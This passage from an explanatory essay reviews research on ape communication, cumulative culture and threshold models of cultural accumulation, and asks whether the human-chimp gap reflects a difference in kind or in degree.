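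This result is now in serious doubt. In *Structure without semantics*, Wartel, Lind and colleagues (2026) ran the same analysis on random data, in which calls had no connection with the situation. About 5% of runs should have given a significant result by chance, but 34.5% did, and 84.3% did when the random data had the same gaps as the real data. They also shuffled the names of the calls in the real data 10,000 times, and in 26% of the shuffled versions the types of call looked at least as distinct as in the original. Taken literally, this means the recordings don't even show that single calls differ in meaning. Most likely, there were too few recordings (only five of the rarest combination), so bonobos may still combine calls as Berthet and colleagues thought.

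The chimp study used a larger sample and a simpler method. In *Versatile use of chimpanzee call combinations promotes meaning expansion*, Girard-Buttoz, Neumann and colleagues (2025) analysed 4,323 utterances by 53 chimps in the Taï forest, including 734 pairs of calls. They listed 22 kinds of event, such as feeding, resting and nesting, and estimated how often each call or pair occurred during each. This gave every call and pair a list of proportions, and they measured the distance between the lists. If a pair is close to both of its calls, it probably adds their meanings together. If it is close to only one, the other call probably narrows that meaning. If it is far from every single call, it probably has a meaning of its own.

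Among 16 pairs, the researchers found examples of all these patterns. Chimps usually hoo when feeding, travelling or resting, and pant when approaching others, being friendly or playing. But they produce a hoo followed by a pant almost only when nesting. This pair is more like an idiom such as "go ape" than a compositional phrase, because nobody could work out its meaning from its parts. Order also mattered in some pairs. Chimps mostly produced a hoo followed by a grunt when feeding, while a grunt followed by a hoo was more common when they were travelling or rejoining others.

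Girard-Buttoz and colleagues did not play the pairs back to other chimps, so their findings show when chimps call but not what listeners understand. An earlier study, *Call combinations and compositional processing in wild chimpanzees* (2023), played back a pair of calls that chimps make when they meet a snake. Listeners reacted most strongly to the pair. But Klinedinst points out that they could react similarly to two separate messages from the same caller, a warning of danger and a request for company, without any rule for combining them.

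Klinedinst also objects that neither 2025 study established a general rule. A person who knows the words "bad" and "mopper" understands "bad mopper" the first time they hear it, which shows that they are using a rule and haven't memorised the phrase. Nobody has shown that wild chimps can do the same with a new pair of calls. If chimps have to learn or inherit each pair separately, they have a longer list of signals than people used to think, but no general rule for combining them.

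### Is general learning enough?

If only humans can learn a full language, we may have special brain machinery for grammar, or we may just be better learners. Alex Zhu defended a version of the second view in a 2020 essay. Zhu calls the mastery of language a phase transition, after which human abilities jumped far beyond those of other animals. Language let individuals think arbitrarily complex thoughts and let the species pass on what it knew. Yet Zhu doubts that the ability to learn language was especially hard to evolve. Animals such as Washoe learned simple signs that evolution had not prepared them for. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, learned to write fluent English by predicting the next word, a simple and general method. Zhu quotes its continuation of a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, which is fluent but describes the unicorns as having four horns.

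Later language models have made this evidence much stronger. They write and understand long, complicated sentences in many languages, although nobody programs the grammar into them. *Advancing Our Understanding of the Link between Statistical Learning and Language Acquisition* (2012) recounts the argument by Chomsky and others that a general learning mechanism is not enough to learn language, because language is too complex and the speech that children hear is too limited. The models' abilities refute the claim about complexity.

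Language models do much less to refute the claim about children. Yang estimates that children have heard roughly 1.1 million utterances by the time they begin to put two words together. GPT-2 learned from about eight million web pages, and its successors have read far more. Children may need inborn help that models can replace with more reading. Engineers also designed these networks to relate each word to all the words before it, which is very useful for grammar. Because every model learned from text that people had already written, the models are good evidence about how hard it is to learn an existing language, but poor evidence about how a species without language could start one.

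Nim is hard for Zhu to explain, because if general learning is enough for language, a clever chimp among people who signed all day should have got further. The best answer is probably that chimps are general learners with too little capacity. Capacity matters in language models too. Small networks produce broken or wandering text, while much larger ones of a similar design write coherently for pages. This makes the capacity explanation more believable, though it doesn't prove that a chimp with a bigger brain would learn to talk.

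Zhu also needs to explain why no other species has language. Zhu suggests that the first species to master it takes over so quickly that no second one has time to appear. That might explain why there are no other full languages, but not why there are no simple ones, since a small bird with a little grammar would be unlikely to take over. Zhu also suggests that a species needs a certain amount of general intelligence before language is worth having, which fits the evidence from apes better.

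### How far from zero are chimps?

*Utterance evolution* (Crockford, Wittig and Girard‐Buttoz, 2026), a review of animal communication, divides the route to language into four transitions. Animals start to combine signals flexibly, learn combinations from one another, change meanings in several ways, and finally use rules of syntax. Chimps already combine their calls flexibly and seem to change meanings in several ways. Crockford and colleagues conclude that only humans have so far shown communication that can generate new meanings freely, but that nobody should assume other species can't.

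If chimp calls have nested structure, it is most likely to appear in longer sequences. Chimps string together up to eight different types of call, and most of the pairs that researchers have identified also occur inside sequences of three. If a pair keeps its meaning there and the third call modifies the pair as a whole, the pair would be a unit inside a larger unit, which Kanzi apparently couldn't manage in English. Nobody has yet tested this. *Non-adjacent dependency processing (or lack thereof) in bonobos* (2025) found no sign that captive bonobos noticed which sounds belonged together in an artificial grammar. But they did not react to sequences with entirely new sounds either, so they may have been uninterested.

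Chimps' ability to use signs is therefore above zero. Some learn over a hundred from people, and wild chimps probably combine their own calls to express extra meanings. Lyn, Greenfield and Savage-Rumbaugh, whom Patkowski quotes, think chimps and bonobos have the foundation for what a child does with symbols in its second year. But their ability to use symbolic language in the full sense is zero, since nobody has found an ape that can extend its signs without limit. Vinding's argument depends only on this narrower claim, because a child who stayed at the level of its second year could never learn physics either.

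## Is cumulative culture an all-or-nothing ability?

Vinding's other zero-to-one difference is cumulative culture, in which each generation adds to what earlier ones knew. Even a child with a perfect command of language couldn't learn physics if nobody had worked any of it out. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Michael Tomasello and colleagues introduced the term in 1993 because human skills became more complex over the generations and other animals' skills did not seem to.

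People usually compare cumulative culture to a ratchet, a toothed wheel that turns forwards but can't slip back. Somebody improves a tool, other people learn to make the improved version, and whoever has the next idea starts from there. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* points out that even paper clips and dinner forks went through a series of worse designs. Cumulative culture needs good copying as well as invention, because if learners lose an improvement before anybody builds on it, the next generation has to start again from the old version.

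### Explorers without local knowledge

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that accumulated knowledge explains our species' success better than individual cleverness does. Part of his evidence is the fate of nineteenth-century explorers in places where hunter-gatherers had lived for thousands of years. OpenEvo's *Lost explorers* describes how Europeans and Americans died of hunger, thirst, exposure or disease in Australia and the Arctic because they lacked the local people's knowledge. Robert Burke's 1860 expedition had advanced technology and a long time to get used to the Australian desert, but neither helped, according to *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory*.

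Roald Amundsen did much better by learning from local people. He spent two years in the eastern Arctic, and when he reached the South Pole in 1911, he credited his success to what the Inuit had taught him. *The Changing Landscape of Arctic Traditional Food* (Lougheed, 2010) reports that Amundsen's men ate fresh seal and penguin, while Robert Scott's doomed expedition relied on biscuits and tinned meat.

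Such stories are vivid but not very strong evidence, because expeditions fail for many reasons. John Franklin's men, who went looking for the North-West Passage in 1845, ate their dead companions. But *Cannibalism*, a medical review, lists lead poisoning, botulism and scurvy among the proposed explanations for the disaster.

A better case comes from the Inughuit of northern Greenland, who were at home in the Arctic. When outsiders reached them in 1817, they no longer had kayaks, bows or fish spears. About 16 immigrants from Baffin Island later taught them to make and use all three. *Introducing the North Water* quotes one immigrant's recollection that reindeer and salmon were plentiful, but the Inughuit did not shoot the reindeer and did not know the spear for catching salmon. The Inughuit were presumably as clever as anyone else, but there were only about 140 of them in the 1850s, and small,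 isolated groups are more likely to lose skills. Henrich has made the same point using the loss of complex tools in Tasmania.

Individual reasoning can even be dangerous. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains cyanide, and people make it edible by soaking and toasting it at length. Henrich points out that small amounts of cyanide do serious harm over the years but have no noticeable taste. A cook who shortened the recipe, stopping as soon as the food no longer tasted bitter, could slowly poison the family. People can keep a good recipe without understanding it if they copy whoever seems most successful.

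Henrich's examples show that individual cleverness is not enough, but they don't show that it matters little. Burke's men died because they lacked the local culture, even though they had human brains. Nim, the chimp who learned sign language, was surrounded by human culture but absorbed very little of it. A species needs both a stock of knowledge and learners who can absorb it.

### Do apes copy or reinvent?

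Claudio Tennie and colleagues take the strictest view, that chimps have no cumulative culture at all. They think each species has a "zone of latent solutions", the set of skills that an individual could invent alone under suitable conditions. A chimp that watches another scooping algae out of a pond may learn that there is food in the water and that sticks are useful, but it works out the technique for itself. In this view, only humans copy the technique, or "know-how", as van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*. Ape skills could then spread through a group but never go beyond what one ape could invent.

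The best evidence for this view is that captive apes without relevant experience have invented skills that looked like traditions. Chimps have started scooping algae, for example, and gorillas have worked out how to eat nettles. Apes have also failed to copy arbitrary gestures that humans showed them.

Nut cracking is harder to explain in this way. In *Field experiments find no evidence that chimpanzee nut cracking can be independently innovated*, Koops and colleagues (2022) tested wild chimps in the Nimba Mountains of Guinea. These chimps don't crack nuts, although those in nearby Bossou do. Over several experiments, the researchers left out palm nuts with stones, a bunch of palm fruit, nuts that were already open, and finally Coula nuts, which are easier to crack. Each experiment lasted months, but no chimp recorded by the hidden cameras tried to crack a nut, according to the AFP news report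 *Copy or innovate?* (2022). Koops and colleagues concluded that nut cracking may be a product of cumulative culture.

But animals that never try to crack a nut may not want one. *Testing the individual and social learning abilities of task-naïve captive chimpanzees* reports that captive chimps also failed to crack nuts. It also mentions Mawa, a chimp who began cracking nuts in another experiment, apparently without copying anyone, though the researchers in that experiment suspected that Mawa had done it before. So nut cracking may lie inside or outside the zone, and the field test couldn't show whether chimps would have learned from a skilled neighbour.

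### A box that no chimp opened alone

Van Leeuwen and colleagues tested that directly with 66 chimps, who lived in two groups in large forested enclosures at a sanctuary in Zambia. Each group got a box that worked like a vending machine. A chimp had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer and hold it open against a spring, and put the ball into a hole in the drawer. When the drawer slid back, the box released a few peanuts.

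For three months, about 75 balls lay around each box, and no chimp worked out the sequence. Both groups wanted the peanuts enough to break off the lid and eat them in the first week. After those three months, the boxes stayed in the enclosures for another eight. Caretakers checked them only now and then, but never found a ball inside.

The researchers then trained one female from each group, out of sight of the others, in eight daily sessions of about 20 minutes. Over the next two months, the groups had 39 two-hour sessions in which they could watch her and try the box. Fourteen other chimps learned the skill, each after watching at least nine successes. Rachel learned after watching nine and went on to operate the box 926 times, while Renate never succeeded despite watching 406 successes.

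To check that watching made the difference, the researchers tested whether chimps who had seen more successes tended to learn earlier. In their model, a chimp who has seen *n* successes learns 1 + *sn* times as fast as one who has seen none, so *s* is the benefit of each observation. The 95% confidence interval for *s* had a lower limit of 0.461 and no upper limit. At the lower limit, ten observations would make a chimp learn 1 + 10 × 0.461 ≈ 5.6 times as fast. Across the interval, watching would account for between 18.5% and 100% of the cases of learning. The researchers could therefore reject the idea that watching had no effect, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

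The experiment has other weaknesses. Thieves stole recordings of hundreds of failed attempts from the university, so only 71 videos from one group remain to show how hard the chimps had tried. In the second phase, the boxes were in a new place and a person supplied the peanuts, but no control group had these changes without a trained chimp. Van Leeuwen and colleagues also accept that the chimps may have learned only what to use and where to use it by watching, and worked out the rest themselves. But chimps who had seen more successes also solved the task faster once they had begun to handle the box, so watching probably did more than attract them to it.

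The result is a serious problem for the strict view, since the chimps learned from one another a skill that none of them had invented in three months. But this was at most one step of cumulative culture. It involved a single skill, which humans had to introduce, and the researchers report no later improvement to it.

Wild chimps do seem to look for information in this way. For *Chimpanzee culture beyond the conspicuous*, Slania, Gómez-Muñoz and colleagues (2026) followed 28 chimps in Uganda for about 1,100 hours and recorded when one closely watched another. Young chimps did this most at around age five, and more often when the other chimp was eating something rare or hard to process. Adults hardly did it. The community uses no stick tools, so researchers who look only for impressive tool use would miss most of what its young may be learning from others.

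### Bumblebees and migrating chimps

On the day the chimp experiment came out, Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024) published a similar one with bees in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*. They built a box in which a bee had to push a blue tab aside before it could push a red one and reach sugar water. Bees from three colonies had access to closed boxes for three hours a day, for 12 days in two colonies and 24 in the third, and none opened one. Even in training, the bees would not push the blue tab until the researchers put a temporary reward under it.

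The researchers then paired 15 untrained bees with trained ones. Five of the 15 learned to open the box, although nobody had rewarded them for the first step. Only two of the five opened ten or more boxes in later sessions alone. Still, if a bumblebee can learn from another bee what it would not discover alone, that ability can't be what separates humans from other animals, which makes one popular explanation of human success much less likely.

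Other animals can also improve on what they learn from each other. When researchers kept replacing one pigeon in a pair with a newcomer, the pairs found more efficient routes home than fixed pairs or birds flying alone. But a single pigeon could, in theory, have found the best route by itself, and there is little left to improve once a route is nearly straight.

The most ambitious claim about cumulative culture in chimps concerns their toolsets. In the Congo region, chimps use a strong stick to dig a tunnel to an underground termite nest. Then they pull a plant stem through their teeth to give it a brush-like tip, and thread it down the tunnel to fish for termites. Wooden tools rot, so nobody can dig up earlier versions. Gunasekaram, Battiston and colleagues (2024), in *Population connectivity shapes the distribution and complexity of chimpanzee cumulative culture*, instead used genes to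 trace past contact between groups. Females move to new groups when they mature, and can take skills with them.

The researchers compared feeding techniques and genetic links across 35 sites. Toolsets were more strongly associated with past migration than simpler techniques were, according to University of Zurich's *"Genetic Time Machine" Reveals Complex Chimpanzee Cultures*. This fits the idea that chimps rarely invent toolsets and mostly get them from other groups. Sites with a complete toolset also had genetic links to sites where chimps used only simpler versions, so some chimps may have built the set by adding to what they already had.

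Related groups might also use similar tools because they inherited similar inclinations, but that alone wouldn't clearly explain why the links are weaker for simple techniques. Andrea Migliano, one of the researchers, concludes that chimps have cumulative culture "at an early stage of development". This is a reasonable inference, but nobody has watched a chimp toolset improve. Even if the inference is correct, there are only a few examples.

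### Culture without a ceiling

If bees can learn what they can't invent and chimps have added to their tools, accumulation alone does not explain why only humans have power stations. Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, propose that the important difference is how far accumulation can go. They compared human culture with animal cultures and with two other ways animals pass on traits: epigenetic inheritance, in which chemical marks affect how genes work without changing the genes, and lasting effects that parents have on their young. They found accumulation and accurate copying outside human culture too. Leafcutter ants have done something like accumulation for millions of years. Each new queen takes a mouthful of her mother's fungus to start her own colony, and the fungus is now genetically different from its wild relatives.

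All these systems eventually stop developing, while human culture apparently does not. Morgan thinks the reason is how animals represent what they are doing. In Arizona State University's *What makes human culture unique?*, he gives the example of making breakfast for his sons, which involves subgoals such as fetching the pots, cooking and serving, each with its own steps in a particular order. Animals may have trouble imagining long sequences or subgoals, which would limit the skills they could pass on, whereas people can always add another procedure inside the one they have.

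*An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* (Colagè and d'Errico, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of cultural progress. A culture can get better at exploiting one natural phenomenon, such as the sharpness of broken stone, or it can start to exploit new ones, such as fire, glue or poison. The first kind of progress slows down as a tool approaches its best possible form, while in the second, each discovery can open up further possibilities.

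Morgan and Feldman's claim that only human culture is open-ended fits the facts better than scientists' earlier claims, first that only humans had culture and then that only humans had cumulative culture. According to *The transition from animal to human culture*, animal traditions can last for generations but generally do not improve. Models described in *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* suggest that several barriers may keep them from improving. One might still object that Morgan and Feldman have just redrawn the distinction to keep humans unique. Also, nobody can observe that a process has no ceiling, only that it hasn't reached one yet.

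Vinding's claim therefore needs the same correction for culture as for language. Chimps probably have a slight ability to accumulate skills, but they seem to have no ability to accumulate them without limit. That narrower difference is enough for Vinding's argument, because accumulating a few skills, such as making tools to catch termites, would never have led to physics.

Morgan's explanation raises a different difficulty for Vinding. Subgoals inside goals resemble clauses inside clauses, a structure Kanzi had trouble with in English. If one ability to put units inside larger units underlies both language and open-ended culture, Vinding's two steps may be a single step, which would have started in individual brains. The exchange between people that Vinding emphasises would then explain how humans used the ability but not its origin. The evidence for this is still thin, because Morgan and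 Feldman offer the cognitive explanation as a hypothesis. Chimps can manage at least a short sequence of subgoals, since termite fishing involves making one tool in the middle of using another.

### When did the human ratchet start?

The oldest known stone tools, from Lomekwi in Kenya, are about 3.3 million years old, according to *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*. In *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, Key, Williams and colleagues (2025) found no gap in the dates of early African sites long enough to suggest that toolmakers had ever lost the skill. Yet the tools changed very little for over a million years. Either our ancestors copied them faithfully without improving them much, or the tools were simple enough for people to keep reinventing.

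Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, tried to find out when tools became too complicated for reinvention. They counted the steps in each method of making stone tools. For comparison, they used the technologies of chimps and other primates, stones that inexperienced people had worked, and stones that experimenters had flaked at random. Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) gives these ranges:

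| Years ago | Steps in making a tool | Compared with tools that need no cumulative culture |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 to 1.8 million | 1–6 | Within the same range |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 | 4–7 | Overlapping or slightly above |
| After 600,000 | 5–18 | Often far above |

Paige and Perreault conclude that our ancestors depended on cumulative culture by about 600,000 years ago, possibly before the lineages of Neanderthals and modern humans separated. Beginners' attempts, used as a baseline, probably underestimate what a gifted person could invent in a lifetime of practice, and a higher baseline would make the date later. Wooden tools might make it earlier, but few have survived. But the increase from seven steps to 18 is large enough that it would remain with a somewhat different baseline.

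Colagè and d'Errico used a much wider range of evidence. They listed 103 human innovations, from stone hammers to burials, sewing needles and number symbols. For each, they judged the simplest kind of teaching that would have kept it going, then revised about 12% of their scores after consulting specialists. Between roughly 2 million and 400,000 years ago, the most important method was to let learners watch while the expert deliberately made the actions easier to follow. By about 300,000 years ago, experts mostly had to explain their actions as well. Teaching by explanation alone became important only in the last 75,000 years or so.

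They found no abrupt change in teaching. They therefore reject the idea that a single biological change created the modern human mind, although they think the period from 200,000 to 100,000 years ago was decisive for modern language. The scores are informed guesses about how people could have taught, since nobody can observe Stone Age teaching. Teaching could also have changed gradually after a sharper change in ability, because people need time to invent things that are difficult to teach. But the record rules out the simplest account, in which a new ability soon led to a new way of life.

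### The last 100,000 years

Much of the gap between humans and chimps is even more recent. By Colagè and d'Errico's dates, 52 of the 103 innovations first appear consistently within the last 100,000 years, 3% of the period they studied. Bows and arrows are about 65,000 years old and sewing needles about 45,000. The list would look much the same if perishable things had survived better, because the researchers found no clear relation between how well a type of evidence lasts and when it first appears.

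Our species is roughly 300,000 years old, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago and writing about 5,000. *Trust and Cooperation* notes that civilisation has changed dramatically in the last 10,000 years, too quickly for genetic evolution to plausibly explain it. Farming let far more people live close together, so there were more inventors and more people to learn from. Writing let them keep knowledge that nobody remembered.

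Science made the process even faster. *Complexity and technological evolution* describes an old study by Lehman, who counted outstanding contributions in eleven fields, including chemistry, genetics and mathematics. The number of contributions began to rise with the scientific revolution and then grew exponentially. Part of that rise may reflect better records and more scientists, but having more scientists is itself one way culture accumulates.

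Chimps have also had the 12,000 years since farming began, and they built no farms or laboratories, so the difference in ability that existed before then still mattered. But the people who first planted crops had essentially the same brains as the people who later built power stations. Most of the visible difference between the chimp and the physicist in the chimp analogy comes from what humans did long after they had stopped evolving larger brains.

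## How can a small change in ability produce a sudden leap?

Some processes have a threshold, a value at which a small further change in a cause produces a very large change in the outcome. In an epidemic, for example, if each sick person infects 0.9 others on average, the outbreak dies away, but if each infects 1.1, it can spread through a whole country. Several researchers think that culture has a threshold too, and that our ancestors crossed it by getting somewhat better at copying one another. If so, the large difference between chimp and human culture may not require a large difference in the brain.

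### Chains of copying

Suppose one person teaches a skill to one learner, who later teaches it to another, and so on. Let *p* be the transmission fidelity, the chance that a learner copies the skill correctly. The second attempt happens only if the first succeeded, which has probability *p*, the third only if the first two did, which has probability *p*², and so on. The expected length of the chain, up to and including the first failure, is therefore

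1 + *p* + *p*² + *p*³ + … = 1/(1 − *p*)

At *p* = 0.90 the chain lasts 10 attempts on average, at 0.95 it lasts 20, and at 0.99 it lasts 100. Halving the error rate doubles how long the skill lasts, which gives somebody twice as much time to improve it. Every such chain eventually breaks, so this is not yet a threshold.

Enquist, Strimling and colleagues (2010), in *One cultural parent makes no culture*, point out that this is a serious problem for any skill that individuals learn from just one parent. Even at *p* = 0.90, the share of skilled individuals would fall to about 35% of its original level after ten generations. They also report that fidelity as high as 0.9 is rare among humans and rarer in other animals. Even songbirds, which are among the most faithful animal copiers and learn from several tutors, get 15 to 25% of their copying wrong in each generation.

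A threshold appears when learners have more than one teacher. Suppose each learner tries *n* teachers chosen at random, a share *x* of the teachers have the skill, and *p* is the fidelity, or the chance of copying the skill from a teacher who has it. The share with the skill in the next generation is then 1 − (1 − *px*)ⁿ. Enquist and colleagues proved that the skill can persist only if *pn* is greater than 1. With two teachers, the skill dies out at *p* = 0.50, but it persists in a third of the population at 0.55 and in more than 80% at 0.70. With ten teachers, a fidelity of only 0.23 keeps the skill in 90% of the population. Humans can therefore preserve skills with mediocre copying if they have plenty of people to learn from.

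### From keeping skills to accumulating them

The next model is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published result. A group has *n* skills. Each generation keeps a share *p* of them, builds *g* new skills on each one it keeps, and invents *i* more from scratch:

next *n* = *p*(1 + *g*)*n* + *i*

Here *p* describes the whole group, so it can be higher than the success rate of a single lesson. If *p*(1 + *g*) is less than 1, the stock of skills levels off at *i*/(1 − *p*(1 + *g*)), where new skills exactly replace lost ones. If it is 1 or more, the stock never stops growing. With *g* = 0.05 and *i* = 1, the threshold is at *p* = 1/1.05, or about 0.952. A group that starts with no skills then develops like this:

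| *p* | Skills after 100 generations | After 1,000 generations | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 0.95 | 89 | 367 | 400 |
| 0.96 | 152 | about 361,000 | No limit |

All three groups copy, improve and invent, and they differ only in how well they copy. An observer who saw only the last column might still conclude that the third group had an ability the others lacked. But the leap takes a long time. After 100 generations, or about 2,500 years, the third group still has fewer than twice as many skills as the second, so a gradual archaeological record is compatible with a threshold.

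Doubling inventiveness, *i*, at *p* = 0.90 raises the final stock from 18 to 36 but does not remove the ceiling. Getting better at building on existing skills would work as well as better copying. Raising *g* from 0.05 to 0.12 at *p* = 0.90 gives exactly the same growth as raising *p* to 0.96.

Real cultures can't grow without limit in this way, because each learner has only one lifetime. In the simulations in *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, individuals had a fixed amount of effort to spend on copying and innovating. The most complex culture they could sustain grew in proportion to that amount, and shrank as copying took more effort. People have raised this limit by making knowledge easier to learn. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* lists simpler steps, general principles and teaching among the later improvements, and describes compulsory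 schooling as a response to the Industrial Revolution.

### Simulated cultures and simulated brains

Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, simulated accumulation in more detail. Each group could discover up to ten basic traits and started with two of them. In each of 5,000 successive events, the group invented another basic trait, combined two traits, modified one or lost one. The researchers varied the probabilities of these four events and made less useful traits more likely to disappear.

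Complex cultures developed only when losses made up half of all events or fewer. At exactly half, there was a little accumulation, and at 40% there was a large jump in the number, complexity and usefulness of the traits. On its own, the loss rate explained 75% of the variation in a combined measure of cumulative culture. Combination explained 30% and modification 10%, while invention from scratch had no significant effect. (The figures add up to more than 100% because the rates depended on one another and the researchers tested each separately.)

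The position of this threshold follows mostly from arithmetic. If more than half of the events are losses, traits disappear faster than they appear, so nothing can build up. Lewis and Laland therefore ran further simulations in which the four rates varied independently, and the loss rate still mattered most. But they used the loss rate as a stand-in for fidelity and did not simulate the copying itself. They also noted that there were no data on how faithfully different species copy. A threshold could separate chimps from humans, but we can't tell from their simulations where either species is relative to it.

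*The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) simulates brains and culture evolving together. The simulation started with 50 groups of ten individuals and ran for 200,000 generations, which the paper equates with five to six million years. A bigger brain could hold more knowledge but raised the risk of death, while useful knowledge lowered that risk. Individuals learned either alone or from others. Fidelity in this model is the average share of a teacher's knowledge that a learner acquires, so its values aren't comparable with those of *p* above.

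When everybody began as a social learner, large brains and social learning evolved under a wide range of conditions once fidelity was above about 0.85. Fidelity had to be close to 1 under the more realistic assumption that everybody began by learning alone. Above the threshold, brains and knowledge could keep growing together, because more knowledge made bigger brains worth having and bigger brains could hold more knowledge.

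Besides copying accurately, the ancestors had to be fairly good at learning alone, since otherwise there was little worth copying, but not so good that copying was pointless. Their environment had to reward knowledge well, and reproduction had to be fairly equal, because when the most knowledgeable individuals had most of the offspring, populations filled up with big-brained lone learners and often died out.

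The exact figures are not very informative, because Muthukrishna and colleagues chose some settings for convenience and say that they "stacked the deck somewhat against social learning". The difference between the two starting points is more useful because it suggests why a species might not reach cumulative culture even if it would benefit greatly from it.

### The fitness valley

Someone who copies a lone learner usually gets a slightly worse version of what they could have found out themselves. Copying becomes extremely valuable once there is knowledge that nobody could discover alone, but such knowledge builds up only if many individuals already copy well. Biologists call this obstacle a fitness valley. The population would have to go through a stage in which individuals have fewer offspring before reaching one in which they have more, and natural selection works against the first step.

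Boyd and Richerson (1996), in *Why Culture is Common, but Cultural Evolution is Rare*, worked out the conditions for such a valley. In their simpler model, an individual has a chance *d* of discovering a skill alone. A copier observes *n* others and learns the skill if at least one of them has it, or otherwise tries alone. The skill adds *D* to an individual's fitness, and the mental machinery for copying costs *K*. If the environment never changes and both ways of learning take the same effort, copying can spread among lone learners only if

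[1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ] × (1 − *d*)*D* > *K*

The part in square brackets is the chance that a copier sees somebody with the skill. The rest is the advantage of learning it for certain over trying alone.

Suppose only 1% of individuals discover a difficult skill, and a copier observes ten others. There is less than a 10% chance that any of them has it, so the ability to copy is worth only about 9% of *D*. Once copiers are common and nearly everybody has the skill, the same ability is worth 99% of *D*. If the machinery for copying has a disadvantage equal to 20% of *D*, it would benefit a population of copiers, but it could never spread from the first few. With an easier skill that 20% of individuals discover alone, copying would be worth about 71% of *D* to the first copiers, so copying is hardest to establish for the skills that individuals rarely discover alone.

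This model includes only one skill, which does not improve. Boyd and Richerson's second model allows improvement over the generations, but copying is still much harder to establish than to maintain. Simpler kinds of social learning avoid this problem. A young monkey that follows its mother to food will learn to eat much the same things, even if it never watches what she eats. But this kind of learning doesn't pass on improvements.

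Other models also suggest that careful copying brings too little benefit at first. In *Conditions under which faithful cultural transmission through teaching promotes cumulative cultural evolution* (2023), Nakata and Takezawa simulated learners who divided limited time between lessons and exploring on their own. Longer lessons helped only when the task was too hard to master alone. Nakata and Takezawa describe a similar pattern in experiments with people, where teaching led to better baskets over the generations but made no significant difference to paper aeroplanes. *The evolution of high-fidelity social learning* (2020) reports that faithful copying evolves more robustly when skills are simple, although it is complex skills that depend on it.

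Improving a skill can also be a poor use of an individual's time. Miu, Rendell and colleagues (2024), in *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution*, ran a computer tournament between 51 strategies for learning and improving behaviours. Improved behaviours brought larger rewards, but spending time on improving them generally did not, and strategies that simply copied did well once others had made the improvements. But Miu and colleagues write that the rarity of cumulative culture "remains a mystery".

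If the valley keeps other species out, something must have helped our ancestors across. Boyd and Richerson mention that learning by observation could have been a by-product of upright walking, vocal communication or deception. Muthukrishna and colleagues suggest that competition with rivals improved our ancestors' understanding of other minds, which later made them better learners. Both ideas are guesses. The valley is also a less convincing explanation for chimps than for most animals, because existing social learning makes it shallower, and van Leeuwen and colleagues' experiment with the peanut machine suggests that chimps already learn from one another.

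### Is better copying the right explanation?

Some researchers think these models overstate the importance of copying. *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution* argues that a general capacity for faithful imitation is neither necessary nor sufficient for traditions. For example, *Culture without copying or selection* describes a simulation in which learners changed what they copied, but always towards the same form. The closer a tradition was to that form, the more faithfully they reproduced it. A species would then have no single value of *p*, and it might be above the threshold for one kind of skill and below it for another. Many songbirds imitate songs but little or nothing else. Still, shared habits of thought can't replace copying for complicated technology such as a power station, because they wouldn't lead learners to a working design.

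A group can also pass the threshold by growing larger, without any change in the brain. Enquist and colleagues show that chance can wipe out any skill in a finite population, but that this quickly becomes very rare as the population grows. The loss of kayaks and bows in the small Inughuit population fits this well.

Experiments with people also support the idea that group size matters. In *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution*, Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024) review evidence that skills accumulate more readily in larger or partly connected groups. They also describe a study in which people learned better from two demonstrators than from two lessons with the same one. In their own experiment, 570 people combined virtual materials to discover tools, which they needed to discover further tools. Groups of four scored higher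 than groups of two, but they also put in twice as many hours in total, so part of their lead may reflect the extra work.

Human brain volume roughly doubled over about two million years. In *Through Time and Across Traits*, Ben-Dor and Barkai (2026) argue that crossing a threshold might start such a trend but can't explain why it continued for so long. Feedback between brains and culture could have sustained it, but only while populations were large and connected enough for gains to exceed losses. They argue that cultural models don't explain why populations met this condition, or where the extra energy for a larger brain came from. They conclude that culture amplified the trend without determining its direction.

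They prefer their own hypothesis, that humans kept depleting the largest prey and then needed better tools and bigger brains to catch smaller, faster animals. It comes out best on the five questions they use to judge the rival theories, but they devised those questions themselves, so the ranking deserves some caution. The objection about population is only partly fair to Muthukrishna and colleagues, because more knowledge allows groups to grow in their simulation. But they fixed the number of groups and the rate of migration between them, so they assumed much of the connection that accumulating knowledge requires.

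The objection about energy is stronger, but it concerns the growth of the brain more than the growth of culture. Ben-Dor and Barkai themselves note that human brains have shrunk since the last ice age ended. People invented farming, writing and science during that time. Culture could have crossed a threshold even if hunting was the main reason for larger brains.

### Small changes far from a threshold

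A threshold would explain how a difference in degree between individual humans and chimps could produce a difference in kind between the species. No new brain module would be necessary. A somewhat better memory, closer attention to other people and larger groups might together have been enough to turn a culture that could develop only so far into one that could keep developing.

In the illustrative model, raising *p* by one percentage point has a dramatic effect on the final outcome only near 0.952. Raising it from 0.80 to 0.81 increases the final stock only from 6.3 skills to 6.7. Raising it from 0.97 to 0.98 speeds up long-run growth from about 1.9% to 2.9% per generation, which matters a great deal over time, but growth already has no ceiling at 0.97. Anyone who expects from this mechanism alone that a slightly better mind will leave humans as far behind as humans left chimps is assuming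 that there is another threshold just above us.

We can't tell from the models whether there is another threshold. The illustrative model has only one because it includes only one self-reinforcing process, in which old skills help build new ones. A different ability could have its own threshold, but the size of the leap from chimps to humans isn't evidence that such an ability exists.

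## Can a leap of that kind happen a second time?

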